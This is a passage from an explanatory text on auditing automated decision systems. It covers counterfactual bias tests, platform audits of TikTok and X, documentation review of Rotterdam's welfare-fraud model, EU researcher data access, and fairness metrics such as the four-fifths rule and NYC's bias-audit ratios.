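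### Changing one attribute at a time

Swapping the name on a résumé is an example of a *counterfactual test*. The auditor asks what the system would have done with the same person if only one attribute had been different. If she can query the system directly, she can ask this about each decision separately.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, sets out a procedure. Suppose a hiring tool gives an applicant with features *x* the score *s*(*x*). The auditor changes the applicant's protected attributes to those of the favoured group, leaves the qualifications alone, and asks for a new score. If *x*′ is the altered applicant, the shift is

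Δ(*x*) = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′)

A negative shift means that the original attributes lowered the score. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, the auditor flags the decision.

Without access to a commercial hiring product, Barach trained a simple model on US census data, using an income above $50,000 as a proxy for advancing to the next round. The protected attributes were sex, race and being over 40. The model gave one applicant 28.1 points and rejected them. When Barach changed the protected attributes, the same applicant scored 66.3 and advanced. About 0.9% of the model's decisions were rejections that changing these attributes would have reversed.

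A result like this gives a rejected applicant something specific to dispute, which a group average does not. The accompanying explanation is less convincing. It attributes 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race, which accounts for only 21.5 points of a shift of about 38, probably because the method uses a second, simpler model to divide the shift among its causes. Barach also reports that the size of the shift identifies unfairly changed decisions much better than group membership does, but this shows little because Barach defines a changed decision as one that flips under the same test.

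A more basic difficulty is that the features the auditor holds fixed may also indicate the attribute being tested. A résumé given a man's name may still mention a women's college, or two years away from work to look after a baby. If a model ignores names but penalises the gap in employment, it will treat the versions with a man's and a woman's name alike and pass the test.

In Barach's results, the model at first advanced women at 7.8% of the rate for men, and reversing every flagged decision raised that figure to only 44.9%. Barach had classed education and weekly working hours as legitimate qualifications, but both are correlated with the protected attributes. The problem is even clearer with the hospital software that predicted patients' costs, because race was not among its inputs and an auditor would have had no race value to change.

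The auditor could also change the correlated features, but she would have to choose which ones. One person may think long working hours are a fair reason to prefer an applicant, while another sees them as a stand-in for having no children to look after. More queries won't settle that disagreement. A flipped decision is strong evidence that the model uses the attribute. If the decision doesn't flip, she knows only that her changes weren't enough to alter it, so she should also compare outcomes among real applicants.

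### How long a finding lasts

A black-box test describes a system as it was on the days of the test. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat earlier sock-puppet audits that had measured how location, watching, liking and following affect what TikTok recommends. The work took about nine person-months.

Some of the trouble came from the original audits. One team had published code with essential parts missing, and the other team's link led to a repository that did not exist or was closed. The papers did not always give details such as how long an account should watch each video. In some set-ups, accounts had spent less time watching the videos they were supposed to be interested in than watching other videos, which may have given TikTok the wrong signal.

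TikTok had changed as well. About a quarter of the videos were now advertisements, and the structure of the site's pages changed several times during the audit. TikTok banned five of the researchers' accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more after it. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up.

The earlier audits had found that following a creator influenced recommendations most, but in early 2025 Mosnar and colleagues found that watching did. They also ran two accounts that behaved identically, to measure how much feeds vary by chance. Judged by hashtags, the two feeds were only 10% similar on average, compared with 35% in one of the earlier audits. So if an auditor compares one left-leaning account with one right-leaning account and finds that their feeds are 90% different, the difference may be due entirely to chance.

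The size of the effect also depended on the measure of similarity. By a strict count of shared hashtags, changing an account's country usually made its feed about ten times less similar to those of American accounts. By a looser measure, similarity fell only from 80–90% to about 65%.

Mosnar and colleagues then asked TikTok for the personal data it held on their accounts. The viewing histories matched almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts, as they were for genuine users who had used only the website. TikTok's recommender may therefore never have registered those actions, so the finding that watching matters more could be a side effect of testing through a web browser.

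It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement with the earlier audits comes from a new algorithm, new videos or flaws in the original methods. A regulator checking whether a platform has fixed a fault would need to run the same test before and after the change, and to keep both the code and the recommended videos.

### Where outsiders test

Outside audits concentrate on systems that are easy to reach. In Bandy's review, 25 of the 62 audits concerned search. By the end of 2024, Urman and colleagues had counted 176 audits, 78 of them on search. Google Search was examined in 67 studies and TikTok in only five. Since 2018, more than two-thirds of each year's studies have looked at distortion, such as misleading or one-sided results, while discrimination has received much less attention.

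The studies are just as skewed by language and region. English was the focus of 132 studies (75.4%), followed by German with 15. None focused on Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers. The United States was the setting for 100 studies and Germany for 24, while India appeared only in comparisons of four or more countries. Urman and colleagues searched for papers in English, which could exaggerate the pattern, but they found no empirical audits when they also searched for ones published in Mandarin and five European languages other than English.

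These gaps matter even when a platform uses the same algorithm everywhere, because the algorithm has different material to choose from in each language. A search engine that gives reliable medical information in English may have much less to show in Hindi. A finding about left- and right-leaning content in the United States may not hold in a country with six parties, or in one where the government censors the press.

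Urman and colleagues left out systems that ordinary people can't use directly, such as the facial recognition software used by police.

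## Reviewing code, data and documents from the inside

Members of the public cannot run test photographs through a police force's facial recognition software or ask a welfare office how its fraud model would score an invented claimant. To audit such a system, an auditor needs access to the organisation's own documents, training data, code or model. Organisations seldom hand over all of these, so she also has to work out how much she can conclude from what she gets.

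### Reading the records

In a *documentation review*, an auditor collects the records an organisation made while it built, bought and ran a system, and compares them with each other. For a hiring score, she would probably ask for:

- the statement of what the score is for, and who approved it
- data sheets that describe where the training data came from and whom they cover
- test reports, including those for versions the company rejected
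- the log of changes to the model, its settings and its cut-offs
- complaints from applicants, and what the company did about them
- minutes of the meetings where managers decided to launch the system or keep it running

An auditor who reads a single document mostly learns what its author wanted to put on record, and she learns more by finding where two documents disagree. The purpose statement might describe the score as an aid to recruiters, while the change log shows that an employer had the software reject everyone who scored below 3. A test report from March is weak evidence about a model that engineers retrained in May. If older applicants complained all spring and the minutes omit the complaints, she can ask whoever chaired the meetings why.

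Auditors can also interview staff, who may not work the way the manual describes. An auditor might ask recruiters what they do with a score of 2 before mentioning the written policy. Diakopoulos notes that audits of an organisation's governance may borrow methods from journalism and ethnography to establish "who knew what, where, and when".

A record may be missing because nobody did the work, because somebody did it without writing it down, or because the organisation doesn't want to share it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American non-profit, ran into this problem when it asked government agencies about Fraudcaster, a product that flags people for benefits fraud. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that some agencies released contracts requiring the vendor to deliver validation tests. When EPIC asked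 for the results, the agencies stonewalled or said the results were confidential. EPIC therefore couldn't tell whether anyone had run the tests, which an auditor with the power to question staff could have found out.

Missing documentation can itself be an audit finding. American law requires makers of medical devices to keep a design history file, which records how they developed a product and assessed its risks, so an auditor can fault a manufacturer for not having one. Even where no law requires a record, its absence limits what anyone can conclude, as with the search keywords that Barcelona's employment agency never kept. An auditor can ask a team to write the missing documents afterwards, which helps the next auditor, but documents written after launch are poor evidence of what the team checked beforehand.

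### Five stages of an internal audit

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, turned this kind of review into a procedure for a company's own auditors. They illustrate it with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients, one who wants a photo booth that takes the picture when people smile and another who wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

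1. *Scoping.* The auditors establish what the product is for and which principles the company has promised to follow. The product team supplies its requirements document, and the auditors write an ethical review and an assessment of the product's likely effects on society. They hardly touch the system at this point.
2. *Mapping.* The auditors find out who built which part and interview them. They also begin a *failure modes and effects analysis*, a method from safety engineering in which they list the ways a product could fail and what would follow. If the child-abuse tool raises a false alarm, a family may be split up, and if it misses a case, a child may die. The smile detector could shut out some autistic people, whose expressions it may not recognise.
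3. *Artifact collection.* The auditors work through a checklist of documents that ought to exist. These include a *datasheet*, which describes the training data, and a *model card*, which describes the model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups. In the photo-booth example, the datasheet shows that 77.8% of the people in the training pictures are 45 or younger.
4. *Testing.* The auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the failures that worried them most during mapping. They then rate each risk by how likely and how severe it is.
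5. *Reflection.* The auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage and agree a plan for repairs with the engineers. They gather the evidence into a design history file and write a summary report. The photo-booth company might retrain its model on more varied faces, while the consultancy might cancel the child-abuse project.

The order seems sensible because the auditors fix the standard before they see any results, which makes it harder to pick a lenient one later, and they finish while the company can still abandon the product. But both clients are invented, so the examples explain the procedure without showing that it works. Raji and colleagues also do not say how large a difference between groups a company should accept. They acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and treat internal audits as one part of a larger system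 of checks.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Outsiders occasionally obtain enough material to do similar work. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to predict which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients were breaking the rules. The consultancy Accenture had helped to build it. The model took 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and gave each person a score between 0 and 1. In an average year the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers. (Feathers writes that the city used the model to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people, which seems to confuse the people it scored with the people it investigated.)

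In March 2023 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *Wired* published an investigation of the model. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, explain how the reporters obtained it. They contacted dozens of cities, and none disclosed as much as Rotterdam. The city first released the training code, the list of variables, its own performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. Over the following year it added the model file. It refused to release the training data, on privacy grounds, and sent charts of each variable instead. The reporters found the real data, without names or postcodes, in the code behind the charts. The city later confirmed that this was a mistake and asked them to delete the data, but they kept it until publication.

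By comparing the documents, the reporters found that the city's code included a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but that the handbook didn't mention it. The city confirmed that nobody had used the script. The reporters could not have learned this by testing the model. The city says it suspended the model in 2021 after similar internal assessments found bias that it could not remove. *Wired*'s story, on the site of the Rainforest Journalism Fund, instead attributes the suspension to government-backed auditors' findings that people couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of the data could bias the results. Both reasons may have played a part.

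The training data obviously underrepresented young people. It contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. Age still affected the scores more than any other variable, and younger people scored higher, so the model had learned to give them higher scores on the basis of very few examples.

Because they had the model on their own computers, the reporters could also run a counterfactual test, scoring everyone in the data once as a man and once as a woman. In the original data, women scored about 0.01 higher than men on average. When only gender differed, the gap was almost 0.02, so other characteristics had offset about half of the penalty for being a woman. Parents were over-represented among the high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7, but when the reporters gave everyone one child, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the difference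 came from characteristics that tend to go with being a parent, such as having been in a relationship. The language variables had a larger effect. The same people were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged with poor Dutch as with good Dutch.

Even with all this, Braun and colleagues could not say whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. The city had withheld the results of past investigations, so the reporters could not compare the scores with actual fraud. Some of the people they invented were also implausible, such as a person over 60 with a young child. They had only the version from 2020 and 2021, although the city retrained the model every year.

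### X's recommendation code

A company that publishes its code may still leave out what an auditor needs most. X, formerly Twitter, released much of the code for its recommendation system in 2023 and updated the release in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. Such audits are rare; of the 176 platform audits that Urman and colleagues reviewed, only one inspected source code directly, and it covered news apps.

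Nobody could sensibly read that much code from top to bottom, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from the finished "For You" timeline. They first used X's public statements to list the components worth examining, such as those that use Grok, X's language model. Then they located the code that assembles the timeline and checked which of the components it actually reaches. They traced each piece of information those components use back to its source, until they either found the source in the release or came to something X had not published. They call the second kind of ending a *dead-end*. Finally, they sorted the components into four classes:

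| Class | What an auditor can see | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| I | The logic and the values it uses | A rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II | The logic, but not the values X uses in practice | The reduction for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow |
| III | A request to an outside service and the kind of answer it returns | Grok's labels for spam and violence |
| IV | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra chances to appear |

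Bekavac and Mayer show what this means for a single post, a reply by a paying "verified" user whom the viewer doesn't follow. A model that X has not released predicts the probability of 15 reactions, such as a like or a repost. X multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₁₅*p*₁₅

The code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which cuts the score by about 44% in total. But 0.75 is only the default, and X can set a different value without changing the code. The release also contains 30 weights, all of which default to zero. Those defaults would give every post a score of zero, so X must keep the real values somewhere else.

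Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends, where the running code depends on something missing from the release. The missing parts include the ranking models, the instructions X gives Grok, the real weights, and the switches that determine which components run. Without them, nobody can tell from the release which reactions X rewards, what Grok classifies as "low quality", or how much a paid checkmark helps. In 2023 the code multiplied a verified author's score by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 those boosts had disappeared or remained only in code that no longer runs. The ranking model still receives the author's verification status, but the release doesn't show how the model uses it.

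The 2025 release still contains unused parts of the 2023 system, which refer to 36 settings that the release no longer defines. An auditor who didn't check whether this code was reachable would have counted these settings as 36 more dead ends, and might have accused X of practices it had dropped.

The released code may also differ from the code X runs, and outsiders have no way to compare the two. In March 2023 X's chief executive said the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but this repository has had only two substantive updates since it first appeared. In January 2026 X published a separate, rewritten version. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse it because they had already begun their work and X's help pages still pointed to the older one. Their findings therefore cover what X published in 2025 and may not describe what users see now.

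### Researchers' access under EU law

The dead-ends show researchers what to ask for. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo yearly audits, and Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to make such requests.

Under paragraph 12, researchers can get data that is already public on a platform. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and need it to study "systemic risks", according to guidance from the European Commission (2025). These risks include illegal content and harm to elections.

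Under paragraph 4, "vetted researchers" can request data that isn't public. They apply to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, which examines the request and passes it to the platform, as *Regulating pressing systemic risks* explains. The Act doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in paragraph 4 that excludes it.

The first route has been open since 2023, but platforms have made it difficult to use. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites evaluations that found platforms delaying or refusing requests. Each platform has its own procedure, and some reject researchers by arguing that a project isn't exclusively about systemic risks in the EU, according to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026). The data researchers receive can also differ from what ordinary users see. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act,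 one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

The second route has hardly started. The EU adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and national coordinators began assessing applications that October, according to a statement on the site of the Belgian regulator Medienrat (2025). *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) expected the first decisions in late February 2026. In May 2026, officials were still meeting platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

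Researchers also have to show that the data they want is necessary and proportionate, which is hard if they don't know what a platform holds. Published code could help, because a researcher who has read X's release can ask for the production values of 30 named weights instead of "data about ranking". But only about 25 services have been designated under the Act (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*), and each has more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 40 doesn't help someone who wants to examine a city's welfare model or an employer's hiring software.

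### How much access does an auditor need?

Auditors disagree about whether they need this material at all. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an auditor with only black-box access will miss too much. Their argument rests on several premises:

- A system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. However many good answers she gets, she can't rule out a bad one elsewhere without further assumptions.
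- A developer who knows the tests can adjust the system to pass them and leave the underlying flaw in place.
- An auditor who finds a fault from outside can't trace it to a component, reliably explain a particular decision, or say much about how to fix it.

Some researchers argue that an auditor with access to a model's internal workings could search for failures more efficiently. She could also use training data and documents to trace a failure to the choice that caused it.

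Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, replied in a blog post, *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). Her main premise is that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, while the people who fix it should find out where and why. She argues that an auditor who also did repairs would be tempted to find only the problems she could repair. She also says she doesn't have to guess at inputs, because she uses all the historical data she can get from companies or regulators to see how a system treated real people. She doesn't care how a system reaches its decisions if it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

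Part of this dispute is about what "black-box access" means. A company's records of its past decisions go well beyond black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, and few outsiders have them. O'Neil shows that an auditor can do a lot without seeing the code, but she doesn't show that queries alone are enough.

O'Neil is right about questions such as "did this system treat Black patients worse last year?" To expose the harm caused by the hospital software that predicted costs, researchers compared its risk scores with patients' health, which they could not have learned from the code. Similarly, the Rotterdam reporters had the code, the model and the training data, but still lacked the outcomes they needed to compare error rates.

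Casper and colleagues are right about systems with no history, such as a new product or a version changed yesterday, about rare failures that past cases may not include, and about developers who prepare for the test. But much of their evidence comes from attacks on image and language models, which can fail because of tiny changes to an input. Access to the internals may add less for a model with a few hundred named inputs. Goyal and colleagues' experiments on small classifiers suggest this, except where a developer has tampered with the answers.

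O'Neil's division between "whether" and "why" also doesn't hold when the standard concerns the reason for a decision. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has concluded that selecting people as high-risk based on language is indirect discrimination by origin. To raise that objection in Rotterdam, the reporters needed the list of inputs and some evidence that the language variables affected the scores, but they didn't need to know who had committed fraud. Similarly, the law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba told Feathers that people who lose benefits can't challenge the decision unless they can pinpoint the reason for it.

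To protect trade secrets, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the company's servers, or work in a secure room on its premises, under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. Financial auditors also had to adapt to automated systems. When companies began to automate their books in the 1950s, auditors kept checking by hand "around the computer", as Raji and colleagues recount. After the Equity Funding fraud and a new anti-corruption law in the 1970s, companies built more controls into their accounting systems, and auditors had to examine the systems directly.

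*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes the middle position that auditors need at least black-box access, and that whether they need more depends on the context. This seems sensible, but the paper also describes the results of black-box audits as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice, which is true only if the company lets the auditor query the same system it uses on everyone else.

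### Proving that the audited system is the one in use

A company could show an auditor one model and use another, either to deceive her or because an engineer updated the model after she saw it. Cryptography can partly solve this problem.

A *cryptographic commitment* works like a sealed envelope. A company runs a program on a file, such as a hiring model, to produce a short string of characters and a secret key. It publishes the string and keeps the key. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and in practice the company can't find a different model that matches the string. The company later gives an auditor the model and the key, and she can check that this is the model it committed to.

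The auditor still doesn't know whether the company uses that model on applicants. To prove that it does, the company would make separate commitments to the model (A), the applicant's data (B) and the score (C) for each decision. It would then add a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets anyone verify, without seeing A, B or C, that running A on B produces C. The auditor would only have to check that A matches the model she audited. If an applicant later disputed the score, a court could order the company to open the commitments.

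*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) applies the idea to a bank that has to prove its credit scores come from the model it declared. The auditor receives a proof and a commitment to the model, but never sees the model's parameters. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) considers proofs about how good a model is. For example, an insurer might prove that the model it uses to approve or deny claims is accurate on a dataset the auditor chooses. The aim is to ensure that only a model that meets the standard can be certified, even if someone tries to cheat.

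Proofs that the same model made every decision would not have helped the people Rotterdam flagged, because the model was the problem. Such proofs also don't show that the applicant's data is true, or what a recruiter does with the score. The company has to build the method into its system before the system makes the decisions, and publish a new commitment whenever it changes the model. If X really updates its algorithm every day or two, someone would have to decide which changes are large enough to need another audit.

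## The fairness numbers an audit reports

Auditors usually report a system's decisions as a few rates, regardless of how they obtained the decisions. Two rates correctly calculated from the same decisions can support opposite conclusions, so whether a system looks fair often depends on which rate the auditor chooses.

### What each number counts

An auditor can calculate the first two measures below from the system's decisions alone. The other three also require knowing the outcomes, such as whether a defendant reoffended. A *positive* is someone the system selects or flags, whether or not that is good for them. A true positive (TP) is someone it flags correctly, and a false positive (FP) is someone it flags wrongly. A false negative (FN) is someone it should have flagged but didn't, and a true negative (TN) is someone it was right not to flag.

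| Measure | Formula | For a score that flags likely reoffenders |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | people selected ÷ people considered | the share of defendants it flags |
| Impact ratio | a group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate | how one group's share compares with the highest |
| True positive rate | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | of those who reoffend, the share it flags |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | of those who don't reoffend, the share it flags |
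| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | of those it flags, the share who reoffend |

### Why error rates conflict

Suppose half the defendants in group A go on to reoffend, and a fifth of those in group B. These shares are the groups' *base rates*. A risk score has a precision of 80% and a true positive rate of 80% for both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
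| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged but don't reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% |

Among people who don't reoffend, the score wrongly flags four times as large a share in group A as in group B. The gap follows from arithmetic. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *b*, true positive rate *t* and precision *p*:

1. *bN* people reoffend, and the score flags *tbN* of them.
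2. Those people are a fraction *p* of everyone it flags, so it flags *tbN*/*p* people altogether.
3. The other people it flags, *tbN*(1 − *p*)/*p* of them, are false positives.
4. Dividing by the (1 − *b*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the general relation:

false positive rate = *t* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*

If two groups have the same *t* and *p* but different base rates, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate, unless the score produces no false positives or no true positives.

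A developer could equalise the false positive rates, but only by giving up equal precision or equal true positive rates. She could have the score flag 12 more people in group B who won't reoffend, which would cut its precision there to 50% and help nobody. Or she could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% by flagging far fewer people there, but at the same precision the score would catch only 10 of the 50 reoffenders instead of 40. Equalising selection rates would require the same trade-off, because the score now flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

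In 2016, ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, disagreed about whether its risk score was fair. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater*, an essay critical of audits, ProPublica found that the score had different false positive rates for Black and White defendants. That is, among defendants who did not reoffend, the share COMPAS had labelled high risk differed by race. Northpointe answered that its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so a judge could rely on a given score about as much for a Black defendant as for a White one.

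In the COMPAS data that Barach uses, 52.3% of Black defendants reoffended within two years, against 39.1% of White defendants. With those base rates, a score with equal precision and equal true positive rates for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.7 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS's true positive rates may not have been equal, so its actual gap could differ. Even so, ProPublica and Northpointe could each be right about their own number, and no audit could have found COMPAS fair by every measure.

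A more accurate score than COMPAS would have wrongly flagged fewer people in both groups, so the formula doesn't show that COMPAS was as fair as it could have been. The base rates are also open to question, since official records cover only the offences the authorities found out about. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

According to ICLR Blogposts, an auditor paid by her client can pick whichever measure the system is likely to pass. She can make this harder to hide by publishing each group's counts of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, so that anyone can calculate all five measures.

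### The four-fifths rule

In hiring, auditors can seldom calculate true or false positive rates, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. They usually report the impact ratio instead, and in the United States they compare it with 0.8, following the *four-fifths rule* in federal guidelines from 1978. A ratio below 0.8 suggests *adverse impact*, which means that a selection procedure puts a group at a disadvantage, whatever the employer intended. The threshold is a rule of thumb for deciding which procedures to examine more closely, and investigators also check whether the gap is statistically significant.

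Suppose an employer selects 100 of 400 applicants from group A (25%) and 19 of 100 from group B (19%). The impact ratio is 0.19 ÷ 0.25 = 0.76, below the 0.80 threshold. Selecting one more person from group B would raise the ratio to 0.80, and the problem would seem to disappear. Rejecting five more people from group A would also raise it to 0.80 but would do nothing for group B. The original gap isn't statistically significant (z ≈ 1.3).

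With large groups, the rule can make the opposite error. If an employer selects 25% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 21% of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 0.84, which passes, even though a gap that large is very unlikely to arise by chance.

The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. If a tool advances 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.92, which looks acceptable, but the second group's rejection rate is five times the first's. Readers can calculate both ratios if the auditor publishes the underlying counts.

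### Scores without a cut-off

Some hiring tools give applicants a score and leave the employer to decide what to do with it, so there may be no selection rate to calculate. The rules under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) use a *scoring rate* for these tools:

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ people in the group

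The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. In a worked example in the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Of the 92 men, 54.3% score above the median, compared with 44.7% of the 76 women, so the ratio for women is 0.82. The rule requires the auditor to calculate this ratio but sets no minimum. Some other ratios in the same example are far below 0.8.

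Few employers set their cut-off at the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio between the two groups' rates is then 1.0. But the employer may interview only the top 20 scorers, and all 20 could be men. An auditor who knows the real cut-off should also calculate selection rates at that cut-off.

### Pooling different jobs

An auditor can also hide a gap by adding jobs together. Suppose a tool screens applicants for two jobs:

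| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 (women) |
| Job 2 | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 (men) |
| Both jobs | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the pooled figures show no gap. Pooling can also create a gap where none exists. If most men apply to an employer that hires half its applicants and most women apply to one that hires a tenth, women will have a much lower pooled hiring rate even if both employers treat everyone alike.

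Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) showed how much this matters in practice in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using the records of pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games intended to measure traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its own database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

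These tools had passed earlier checks. Researchers at pymetrics had pooled the company's results and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny under American law. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics had inspected seven models and found that the company trained them under a constraint to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues also found no such gap in the pooled data, but they did when they tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

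| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 | 47 | 6 | 4 |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

If the models for those positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) says that 26% of Black *applicants* applied to such positions, but that is the share of applications. The share of applicants was 30.7%.)

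In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, explained the pooled result with an example like the two jobs above, in which a model favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. She called that "roughly the pattern we found". The published figures look more like dilution than cancellation, because only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants. Black applicants seem to have done much worse in some positions and only slightly worse, or no worse, in many others, so the average looked acceptable.

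Either way, an auditor should test each position separately. The federal guidelines already apply job by job, while New York's example of a bias audit pools data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues studied only one vendor, whose games may behave differently from software that reads résumés, so their figures can't be used to estimate how common the problem is elsewhere.

### Small groups and combined categories

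Testing each job separately leaves fewer people in each comparison, and so does testing combinations of categories such as race and sex. But an auditor who skips the combinations may miss a gap. If a tool selects 50 of 100 White men, 30 of 100 White women, 30 of 100 Black men and 50 of 100 Black women, its selection rate is 40% for both races and both sexes.

New York's rule requires ratios for combined categories of sex and race. In the culture-fit example, the ratio is 0.65 for Asian applicants overall, but 0.78 for Asian men and only 0.33 for Asian women. In the pymetrics data, when applicants were grouped by sex alone, only 0.6% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against women. When they were grouped by both sex and race, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the equivalent figure for Black men was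 35.4%. Both are higher than the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole, perhaps partly because each group is compared with the best-performing of many more groups.

That effect can be severe when the group with the highest scoring rate is tiny. In the culture-fit example, that rate is 75%, which Hispanic men share with a group of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, his group's rate would have been 100%, and every other group's ratio would have fallen by about a quarter.

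The rule lets an auditor leave a category that makes up less than 2% of the data out of the ratios, but she must explain why and publish its size and rate. Those four men are 2.4% of the sample, so the auditor has to include them. In the city's other example, a résumé-screening tool, the only combined group with a ratio below 0.8 is the 17 Native American women, at 0.79. They are 0.7% of the sample, so the auditor could drop them. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been about 0.90.

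Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes replacing fixed thresholds with tests that adapt to group size. The method calculates the smallest gap an auditor could detect in a group of a given size and identifies a "no-power zone" where there is too little data to conclude anything. For a group of 17 people, reporting "too few to tell" would be more accurate than reporting a pass or a fail, or leaving the result blank.

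### Missing data

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and some employers never ask. In New York's résumé example, the auditor leaves out 250 people for this reason and reports only how many there were. The tool selected 170 of the 390 Black applicants who were counted, and the ratio for this group is 0.84. If 22 of the 250 were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, the true ratio would be below 0.8. An auditor could do this calculation and report how many missing people it would take to reverse her finding.

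About 60% of applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race, and Bommasani and colleagues did not try to guess it. They also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They expect that these omissions made them underestimate the total adverse impact. They probably did undercount the people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who don't.

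New York takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form on which larger American employers report the make-up of their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the form. Auditors could keep using the same categories, but the city's definition would refer to a form that no longer exists.

### What a ratio can't show

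A hiring tool with an impact ratio below 0.8 can still be legal. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer can defend a procedure that has adverse impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Its legality may also depend on whether another procedure would have served the employer as well with less adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't judge either point, because they had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the job and couldn't see which other models pymetrics might have built.

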